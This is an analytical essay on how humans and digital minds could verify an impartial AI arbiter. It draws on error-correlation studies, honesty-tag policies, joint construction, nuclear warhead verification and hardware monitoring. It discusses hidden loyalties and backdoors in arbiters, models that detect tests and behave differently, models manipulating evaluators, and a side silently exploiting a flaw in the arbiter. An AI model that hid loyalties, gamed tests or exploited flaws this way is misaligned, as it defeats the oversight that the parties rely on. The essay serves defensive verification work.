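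Agreement between the two sides' arbiters is good evidence against deliberate bias, but not against a bias that both arbiters share. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the human side's developers slanted their arbiter towards humans, and a 20% chance that the digital side's developers slanted theirs the other way. If the two arbiters give the same rulings, both kinds of slant become very unlikely, because either would have made the rulings differ. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that both arbiters absorbed the same preference for humans from human writing. They would agree whether or not they had absorbed it, so their agreement leaves that chance at 20%.

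Current models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests and 60% on another. Both rates were at least about double what chance would produce. More accurate models shared more errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

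Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2. However many judges with this correlation someone added, the panel would never be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

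*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, by Spiro (2026), found even stronger correlations in forecasting. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro suggests that the models may make similar errors because they learned from much of the same internet text, received similar training from human feedback, and have similar designs. Their errors also varied by subject in much the same way as those of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed, though this comparison covered only five subjects. Models may therefore be inheriting human biases, which would worry the digital side more than the human side.

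### Whether the two sides could get separate enough systems

Buying from different developers helps less than people might expect. Suppose two arbiters each wrongly accept a proportion p of false claims, and the correlation between these errors is ρ. A formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), then gives the proportion that both accept:

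p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each arbiter accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1% of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. With those correlations, both arbiters would accept 4.2% and 3.3% of false claims, respectively. Halving each arbiter's error rate while keeping the same family would lower the shared error rate to 2.0%, a larger reduction than switching to different families.

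In tests on 15 models, pairs from different families did little better than pairs from the same family. Both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same one. On a second measure, same-family pairs did slightly better.

The same study bears on Shulman's suggestion that each side should look inside its own model. Reading the models' judgements from their internal activity instead of their answers reduced the proportion of false claims that both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The improvement came entirely from greater accuracy, because the errors were at least as correlated as before. The study used true or false statements, not disputes between parties, so it doesn't show how often two arbiters would share a preference for humans.

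Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors when nobody knows the right answers. The parties could give both arbiters a pair of statements, exactly one of which must be true, such as "The clinic needs more electricity than the archive" and "The clinic does not need more electricity than the archive". If both arbiters accept both statements, they have made the same error. If this happens in 6 of 100 pairs, they share at least 6 errors.

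Like other consistency checks, this one would miss a prejudice that both arbiters applied consistently, so the parties would still need to run swap tests on each.

The digital side would struggle to achieve real separation. It could train its own arbiter on text by digital minds, but that text might pass on the same preferences if those minds came from models that learned from human writing. The earlier finding of "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up another's traits from unrelated data, makes this harder. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the second model can acquire a related trait instead of the original, so a search for the original could miss the transfer. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute method of retraining that adds a small set of new weights to a model. If so, a side could reduce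 the risk by retraining the full model.

Cost is another obstacle, since a side that can't afford to examine the arbiter may not be able to build a rival to it. If each side does have an arbiter, the parties could measure how independent the two are. They might agree on the correct rulings in 500 sample disputes, then check how often both arbiters got the same dispute wrong and which side those errors helped. If nearly all the shared errors favoured humans, the digital side would have little reason to trust a ruling just because both arbiters agreed on it.

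### Experts whom each side trusts

Most people and digital minds will not run any of these checks themselves. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that they could rely on "trust-chains", in which each person trusts an authority who can verify that some AI system is honest. If different authorities verify different systems and those systems give the same answer, people with no technical knowledge can accept it. Shulman adds that the people who build, train or audit the systems should include some whom each faction already trusts. For example, conservatives might believe an uncomfortable fact from Grok that they would reject from ChatGPT.

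In this dispute, a town might choose a university laboratory, and a digital party might choose an AI auditor from a company that competes with its host. Each expert would examine the arbiter and publish a hash of its findings before seeing the other's. Carro and colleagues' results with panels of judges support keeping the experts apart at first. When three copies of one model had to reach a consensus after a debate, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Discussion among people after a debate made almost no difference, and the best results came from separate votes weighted by confidence.

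The developer might refuse to show its weights to an expert from the other side. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital mind that could help by inspecting private hardware, reporting whether it found a violation, and then discarding its memory of everything else. The inspector's code could be public so both sides could check it, but they would also need assurance that the inspector was running that code and had forgotten the rest of what it saw.

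A chain of trust can fail in several places:

- The party may choose a poor expert, since it lacks the skill to judge one.
- The expert may depend on the developer for access or future work.
- Both experts may rely on the same false record, such as a training log.
- Someone may alter the report before it reaches the party.

If a chain has four links and each independently has a 95% chance of holding, the whole chain has an 81% chance. A second chain helps most when it has different weak points. Suppose each expert has a 20% chance of missing a bias. If their errors are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. If the correlation is 0.5, the formula from Gorbett and colleagues gives 12%. Two experts who use the same interpretability tools could easily miss the same things, so each side should ask its expert which methods and records the conclusion depends on.

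### What a digital party can believe

A digital party running on its opponent's hardware has a more basic problem, because every document it reads passes through that hardware. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden points out that humans control much of what AI systems remember and perceive, and routinely test them on invented scenarios. An AI that received an honest offer could reasonably suspect another test. Likewise, a digital party might be unable to tell whether a report clearing the arbiter really came from its own expert.

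Ordinary security measures don't solve this. The expert could sign the report with a code that nobody else can produce, but the digital party would need software to check the signature, and its host could make that software report a match. Finnveden knows of no way for a language model to check the signature within its own calculations. Searching the internet wouldn't settle it either, because a determined host could repeatedly pause the party and forge pages to answer its searches.

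A copy of the digital party running on another company's hardware could check the signature. Its message to the original would still have to pass through the first host, so the copy would need its own authority to accept or reject the arbiter. The second company might also have an interest in the dispute, which is a reason to place copies with several hosts whose interests conflict.

The digital party may also be related to the arbiter. That could help it understand how the arbiter reasons, but it might share the arbiter's mistakes and so fail to notice them. In an extreme example from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. The human side would also have reason to doubt a digital party that vouched for a related arbiter. Both sides should therefore give more weight to checks that anyone can repeat,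 such as swap tests, than to the digital party's opinion of the arbiter.

Finnveden proposes three policies that could make human statements more credible to AI systems. Companies would never deceive an AI about the kinds of deal they might one day want to offer sincerely. They would choose a string of text and always be honest when it was present. And they would compensate an AI that suffered harm by helping them, especially if someone had deceived it. The last policy requires companies to save the weights of their models, so that later investigators can work out what the companies owe. Finnveden accepts that compensation would need an upper limit, so it would do little for a party that had permanently lost most of its resources.

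Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) develops the second idea in detail. The company would put important statements between "honesty tags" and promise not to lie to an AI or otherwise intentionally deceive it there. Only a few administrators could use the tags, and filters would remove them from everyone else's messages. The company would log each use and publish a quarterly report. The policy makes exceptions for text used in early training, and for models that must withstand every kind of deception and have learned not to trust the tags.

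Forethought wrote this policy for an imaginary company, as a sample that a real one could adopt. The record of promises to actual models is short and mixed. Finnveden describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal if it would reveal whether its values conflicted with its developer's, and kept the main promises. However, the prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trained Claude, and a staff member explained the real situation only when Claude asked for more information. Finnveden also criticises an earlier experiment in which researchers did not follow through after a model confessed.

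A public policy gives an AI some evidence of its own, because future models may read years of online discussion about the policy, including complaints about violations. Forethought thinks advanced models might be able to tell such discussion from a forgery. But the company would still control the tags. If the company was also the digital party's opponent, that party would have to judge whether the company had more to gain from winning the dispute than from keeping its reputation for honesty.

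The tags could also interfere with secret tests of the arbiter. If the company trained the arbiter to recognise them and put them in real case files but not in invented ones, the arbiter could tell which cases were tests. Putting them in the invented files too would break the promise. The company should therefore keep the tags out of all case files and use them only in messages to the digital party, such as an expert's report or an offer to settle.

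## Building and checking an arbiter together

Two sides that distrust each other could share the work of building the arbiter, so that neither has to accept a system that the other built alone. Bostrom and Shulman describe two ways to do this for treaty bots, which carry out agreements, and both would also suit an arbiter.

The parties could build the bot together and keep it transparent to both. This fails if either party cannot detect a subtle flaw that the other slips in. Alternatively, the less skilled party could design the bot, and the more skilled party could inspect and accept it. The less skilled party then has much less reason to fear a hidden trick, because its opponent built no part of the bot. But it must be able to design a bot good enough for the job, and Bostrom and Shulman think many treaty bots would need at least human-level intelligence.

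| | Human side more skilled | Digital side more skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides build the arbiter | The digital side may miss a flaw that human developers plant | Humans may miss a flaw that the digital side plants |
| The less skilled side designs it and the other inspects it | The digital side must design a capable arbiter, probably on hardware that humans own | Humans must design a capable arbiter without depending on the digital side's help |

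Human developers will probably be more skilled at first. A digital party that helped them build an arbiter would have a say in the design but little protection against a planted flaw. If it designed the arbiter itself, it would need chips, data and experience of training models, and its host could watch the work and alter it. The digital party might have to settle for something simpler, such as a short program that applies an agreed formula to meter readings. Both sides could read every line, but the program couldn't weigh conflicting evidence about whether a clinic needed more power than an archive.

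If the digital side later became more skilled, design by humans would look more promising, because humans already know how to build capable language models. But they would have to be careful about their tools, because if AI systems related to the digital party wrote the training code, humans would again have to search for flaws planted by a more skilled opponent.

The inspecting side could also exploit an accidental flaw. If the digital side finds that a certain phrasing reliably raises an award by 5%, it can accept the arbiter, say nothing, and use the phrasing in every submission. To make this harder, the humans could retrain the arbiter with a new random seed after the inspection and keep the final weights secret, though any weakness caused by the training data would probably return.

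### Handing resources to a jointly built machine

In an online discussion of how AIs might enforce agreements, the computer engineer Wei Dai described a more thorough kind of joint construction. Two AIs bargain until they agree on a procedure for making decisions. They then build a new AI that follows the procedure, and each watches the construction to make sure the other doesn't cheat. Finally, they transfer all their resources to the new AI and shut down. Dai called the technology this would require "secure joint construction". In a dispute between humans and digital minds, the two sides could transfer control of only the disputed resource, and neither would have to shut down.

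Dai modelled the idea as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Suppose the two sides share an electricity grid. A side cooperates by keeping to its agreed share and defects by taking more. In the table, the humans' payoff comes first.

| | Digital side cooperates | Digital side defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
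| Humans defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the digital side cooperates, the humans get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If it defects, they get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The digital side faces the same choice, so both defect and each gets 1.

Dai then adds a trusted construction service. Each player sends it the text of a program, and it builds one machine for each different program it receives. The players choose whether to transfer their resources to a machine, which then makes their moves for them. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if both of them submitted it and transferred their resources, and otherwise defects.

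If both transfer, the machine cooperates for both and each gets 3. If only the humans transfer, the machine defects on their behalf, and the most the digital side can get is 1, by defecting too. The result is the same if the digital side submits a different program, so neither side can gain by backing out. Transferring is also safe, because a side that transfers alone still gets at least 1, as it would have without the service.

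The model doesn't guarantee cooperation. If each side expects the other not to transfer, neither gains by transferring alone, and both may stay at 1. The model doesn't guarantee a fair bargain either. The program could toss a coin and, on tails, defect for the humans while cooperating for the digital side. The humans would then get 4 on average and the digital side 1.5, which is still more than the 1 it would get without the transfers. Bostrom and Shulman likewise expect treaty bots to make more deals possible, but not necessarily to solve the problem of bargaining over them.

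Another participant had pressed Dai for a rigorous example, because mistakes are easy to overlook in an informal account. The model is precise, but it assumes that the construction service exists and never cheats. Dai acknowledged that the argument takes the necessary technology for granted.

For an arbiter, this assumption leaves out most of the difficulty. Both sides could submit the same file of weights and the service could confirm the match, but both copies might contain the same hidden loyalty. Suppose the digital side thinks there is a probability q of a hidden loyalty that would leave it with 0. It can expect 3(1 − q) if it transfers and 1 if it refuses, so it should transfer only if q is below two thirds. If mutual cooperation were worth 1.2 instead of 3, q would have to be below one sixth. A side that would do almost as well without an arbiter therefore needs stronger evidence before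 accepting one.

### How inspectors check a warhead they may not examine

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. A state that has agreed to dismantle its warheads must convince foreign inspectors that an object is a real warhead. Radiation measurements could help confirm this, but they could also reveal the warhead's design. One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurements but shows only whether the object passed.

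Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) tested such a device, called an information barrier, in a joint exercise in June 2009. The two countries had designed it together, and each had built a copy. They swapped roles for the exercise, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed state and Britain playing the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium in an imaginary bomb. A detector measured gamma radiation from a sealed container, and software compared the readings with those expected from the declared material. The device then showed a green or red light and deleted the data.

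The inspectors used the device four times during the dismantlement, and it confirmed the declared material each time. They also needed to know that nobody had opened the containers between measurements. The host supplied the seals, so the inspectors added glitter in glue, which formed a random pattern that would be hard to copy. They photographed the patterns and compared the pictures in a separate room, where they could use their own software. By the end, they were highly confident that they had followed the same object throughout. But none of their methods could prove that the object had been the declared bomb to begin with, a gap that Norway and the United Kingdom call the "initialisation problem".

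A second exercise, in December 2010, went less smoothly. Britain hosted it at a nuclear weapons site, and Norway acted as the inspectors. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the host put security first and refused to provide plans of the building or explain how the container was made. The inspectors couldn't tell whether the host could fool the detector, and they left unsure how the operations they had discussed fitted into the dismantlement. Auditors of an arbiter could face the same problem if the developer let them run tests but wouldn't explain the system around the model.

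The two countries later tested the device on real plutonium, but they still describe it as a research tool. Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust, which is a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. Inspectors who get on well with their hosts may mistake trust for confidence. The two countries conclude that an inspection system must produce high confidence regardless of how much the two sides trust each other.

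### Why both sides must trust the same instrument

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain why an information barrier is so hard to build. The host must be sure that the device doesn't leak secrets (certification), and the inspectors must be sure that its result is genuine, with no hidden switch to make a fake warhead pass (authentication). The 2009 exercise didn't include a real authentication of the host's equipment. Kütt and Glaser found that after almost thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated a device that met both requirements.

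In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) avoided electronic detectors. They fired neutrons through an object into detectors that form visible bubbles. Suppose a detector behind a genuine warhead would gain 700 bubbles. The host secretly adds 500 before the test, so the final count is 1,200, which is what a detector with no added bubbles would show if nothing were in the way. If a second object is identical, a detector behind it that starts with the same 500 will also show about 1,200, and the inspectors will learn nothing about the object's design. An object that lets more neutrons through might produce 1,350.

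A host could try to cheat by preparing detectors to match a fake. The inspectors therefore choose at random which set of detectors goes with which object. Suppose the host presents one genuine warhead and nine fakes, with one honest set of detectors and nine false ones. There is a 10% chance that the honest set goes to the genuine warhead and everything matches. Otherwise there is a mismatch, and if the test misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the host's total chance of escaping is

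0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

The inspectors can reduce this by repeating the test. Philippe and colleagues tried the method on metal cubes. It clearly detected the addition or removal of one steel cube, but the evidence was weaker when they replaced a steel cube with an aluminium one. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that such physical methods often need specialised hardware and allow only limited, one-time measurements.

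### What carries over from warheads to weights

A developer that wants to keep an arbiter's weights secret is in much the same position as the host. Both sides could agree on a sealed machine that runs tests on the weights and displays only the results. The developer would need certification that the machine doesn't leak the weights, and the other side would need authentication that the results are genuine.

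The initialisation problem also applies to AI arbiters, because a developer could submit an impartial model for testing and use another in real cases. For warheads, *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) suggests that inspectors visit a launch site unannounced and pick a warhead at random from a missile on active duty. Auditors could also arrive unannounced and copy the weights into the sealed tester from the machines running the arbiter in real disputes. Later comparisons would be much easier than for warheads, because auditors could compare hashes.

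But physicists can measure the proportions of different kinds of plutonium, while nobody has a comparable way to measure impartiality. A green light on the sealed machine would mean only that the arbiter had passed the agreed tests. An arbiter might also recognise the tests and behave differently during them, which a warhead can't do. And weights are easy to copy, so a single leak could permanently end the developer's secrecy.

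Norway and Britain also had laboratories where each could take equipment apart. A digital party that runs on rented hardware has nowhere to do this unless another host gives it space.

The history of arms control offers some encouragement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems for limiting arsenals, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and banning tests. These systems all grew out of weaker ones. One earlier system concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Humans and digital minds might make the same mistake if they checked the declared arbiter thoroughly but didn't look for a second model that edited its rulings.

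### An AI that inspects other AIs

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that two countries could jointly design an "evaluations bot" to test each other's models. The bot would run in a data centre that both countries trusted, and would report only its conclusions. Unlike a fixed set of tests, it could come up with new lines of questioning based on earlier answers. Because both countries had helped design it, each could have some assurance that it would test competently and wouldn't leak secrets.

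In November 2024, they rated the feasibility of confidential work by AI systems, including the bot, as medium and estimated that it needed one to four years of development. That estimate depends on models becoming harder to manipulate, since a model under inspection might otherwise manipulate the bot into giving a favourable report. They estimated that a data centre both sides could trust would need one to six years.

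However, Scher and Thiergart also warn that existing tests are very poor at assessing an advanced model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. Impartiality is a propensity, so a bot that ran these tests on an arbiter would give unreliable results, however carefully the two sides had built the bot.

The parties would also have to check the bot for bias. They could test it on models with planted biases, as they might with any other auditor. If it missed biases in favor of humans more often than biases in favor of digital minds, it would be unsuitable. But this test might not reveal a hidden loyalty that made the bot pass one particular arbiter.

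Bostrom and Shulman's inspector that discards its memory would work in a similar way but would itself be a digital mind. The parties could start a fresh copy inside a sealed machine, let it examine everything, and allow it to send out only "biased", "not biased" or "unsure". The inspector couldn't smuggle out the weights in such a short answer, but the answer could still be false.

Using a digital mind as the inspector creates other problems. Bostrom and Shulman argue that an AI capable of informed consent should not work without giving it, so the parties would need the inspector to agree to the work and to losing its memories. The human side might also suspect it of sympathy for other digital minds, so each side could send its own inspector, with the same limits on what it could report.

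### Six ways to check the machines

The parties would also need to watch the machines that train and run the arbiter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check how others use large numbers of AI chips. The table applies these "layers" to an arbiter.

| Layer | What it might reveal about the arbiter | Main weakness |
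|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Which weights and code the chips ran | The chips' suppliers may not be trustworthy |
| Devices that read the data passing between chips | Whether the chips did only the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Whether the chips did extra, undeclared work | Needs separate trusted machines to analyse the results |
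| Whistleblower programmes | Secret changes to data or instructions | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of the training | Some people can lie without detection |
| National intelligence work | Hidden data centres or plans to cheat | Outsiders cannot easily confirm the findings |

Baker and colleagues think the last three layers could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Parties could probably evade the three that rely on hardware until researchers make substantial progress. The paper covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Training an arbiter could take that much computing, but running it might need far fewer chips.

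The layers that rely on staff would work differently if some of the staff were digital minds. A digital mind that had helped train the arbiter could be a valuable witness, but its employer might be able to alter its memory before the interview. A digital party might also have no intelligence service.

All six layers would help confirm which model the operator had trained and used. None would show by itself that the model was impartial.

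### Hardware that neither side controls

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys. The second processor could confirm that the chip was running an approved model, or stop the chip from running anything else. The processor's design would be public so every party could examine it. In a resource dispute, the two parties could set the processor to accept a new version of the arbiter only if both had signed that version.

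Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically possible, though early ones may be less secure and enforce only simple rules. They add that designing tests that a developer can't train a model to fool is still very difficult. Secure hardware could guarantee that the approved arbiter made a ruling, but it couldn't make up for a poor test of the arbiter's impartiality.

Publishing a design also doesn't prove that a particular chip follows it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. They therefore propose a design with no processor that both sides must trust.

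One design monitors the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. A device computes a hash of everything that enters or leaves and sends the hashes to the inspecting side along an optical fibre. A splitter in the fibre gives the operator an identical copy of the light signal, so the operator can confirm that the inspectors receive only the correct hashes but can't interfere with their copy. The inspectors can later choose some hashes and demand the original data, which the operator sends to a secure facility for checking. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one.

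For an arbiter, this could expose an operator that secretly sent it instructions from outside or replaced its rulings before they left the data centre. It wouldn't reveal a hidden loyalty already in the weights. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. They haven't yet built one, and the design depends on physical monitoring of the data centre to rule out hidden connections.

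### A flaw in the shared instrument

Sharing an instrument gives each side a chance to sabotage it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that a party could plant a "verification backdoor" and use it to fake compliance. Such a flaw could do more damage than one in a single arbiter, because it could let every later version of the arbiter pass too. The paper suggests developing the instrument in public and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

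Random selection can protect against tampering with individual parts. Suppose the operator supplies ten copies of a circuit board and has tampered with one. The other side picks one board at random for the instrument and takes the other nine apart. This gives it a 90% chance of finding the altered board. But if the flaw is in the shared design, all ten copies contain it, and comparing them would not reveal it.

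Kütt and Glaser deal with this problem by building an information barrier from an Apple IIe computer. Its processor dates from the 1970s and has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one. The processor's designers could hardly have hidden a flaw in it to defeat weapons inspections that nobody had yet planned. The barrier could detect subtle differences between radioactive sources in two or three minutes.

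An Apple IIe couldn't run a language model, but it could compare two hashes or add up the results of a swap test. The parties could use such a machine for this final step, so that nobody could secretly change a fail to a pass. They would still need modern chips to run the arbiter, and a flaw in those chips could corrupt the results before they reached the old computer.

### One arrangement from start to finish

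The parties could combine these methods with those in earlier sections. In the table, "demonstrated" means researchers have carried out the step on real AI models, and "partly demonstrated" means they have done so only on a small scale or with serious gaps. All the demonstrations come from other settings.

| Step | Status | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on the rule, the tests and how much bias is too much | Only proposed | States have agreed on the design of shared instruments, but nobody has negotiated a specification for this dispute |
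| 2. Train the arbiter together, with a shared random seed and a record that both sides can check | Partly demonstrated | Researchers have checked training records for models with up to 2 billion weights |
| 3. Run swap tests | Demonstrated | Researchers have exchanged labels and positions in cases put to many language models |
| 4. Let each side's experts audit the arbiter separately | Partly demonstrated | Auditors have found many planted biases but also missed many |
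| 5. Seal the approved arbiter and put it to work | Partly demonstrated | Some chips can already protect and identify the model they run, but perhaps not against a determined state |
| 6. Keep checking its rulings | Partly demonstrated | Exact repetition is possible on controlled machines, but the monitored gateway is only a design |
| 7. Allow either side to reopen a ruling if new evidence of bias appears | Only proposed | Courts can overturn human arbitrators' awards, but nobody has tested this remedy on an AI arbiter's stored records |

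The parties should settle the first step before anyone trains the arbiter. They should also decide who will design it, based on which side is more skilled. That could change while the agreement is in force. A digital side that could barely follow the first training run might, a few years later, understand the arbiter better than any human. The parties could therefore agree to rebuild the arbiter at fixed intervals and reconsider each time who should design it and who should inspect it.

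If the arbiter fails a test or an audit, the parties have to return to the second step. But repeated attempts make it easier for a biased arbiter to get through. Suppose the checks catch a biased arbiter 80% of the time, and a developer submits five different biased versions. If each version's chance of being caught is independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

The parties should therefore limit the number of attempts and require the developer to explain each failure before it tries again.

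Once the arbiter has passed, the parties would record the hash of the approved weights and instructions. Changing either would require both sides' signatures and a new round of tests. Either side should be able to suspend the arbiter if the checks reveal a mismatch, but a side that expected to lose could then invent a complaint to stop the process. To make that less tempting, the parties could agree in advance on what happens during a suspension. For example, each side might keep receiving as much electricity as it did in the last month that neither side had challenged.

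A right to reopen rulings is of little use if the parties have kept nothing back to correct them with. Suppose the arbiter divides 1,000 megawatt-hours into 600 for humans and 400 for digital minds. The parties could hand over 90% of each award at once and keep the other 100 megawatt-hours in reserve for six months. If a later audit showed a bias of 0.04 towards humans, the correct awards would be 560 and 440. The humans would already have 540 and the digital minds 360, so the reserve could give 20 to the humans and 80 to the digital minds. The parties couldn't hold back power that a hospital or a digital mind needed immediately, so they would have to take the reserve from less urgent uses.

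The parties should also keep sealed copies of the weights, training record and case files in several places, including some that the digital side's host doesn't control. Auditors could then examine an old ruling with tools that didn't exist when the arbiter made it. The right to reopen a ruling would need a time limit, such as ten years for a permanent division of land, and should require new evidence from the stored files. Otherwise the losing side could keep challenging the ruling, and the winner could never safely build on the land.
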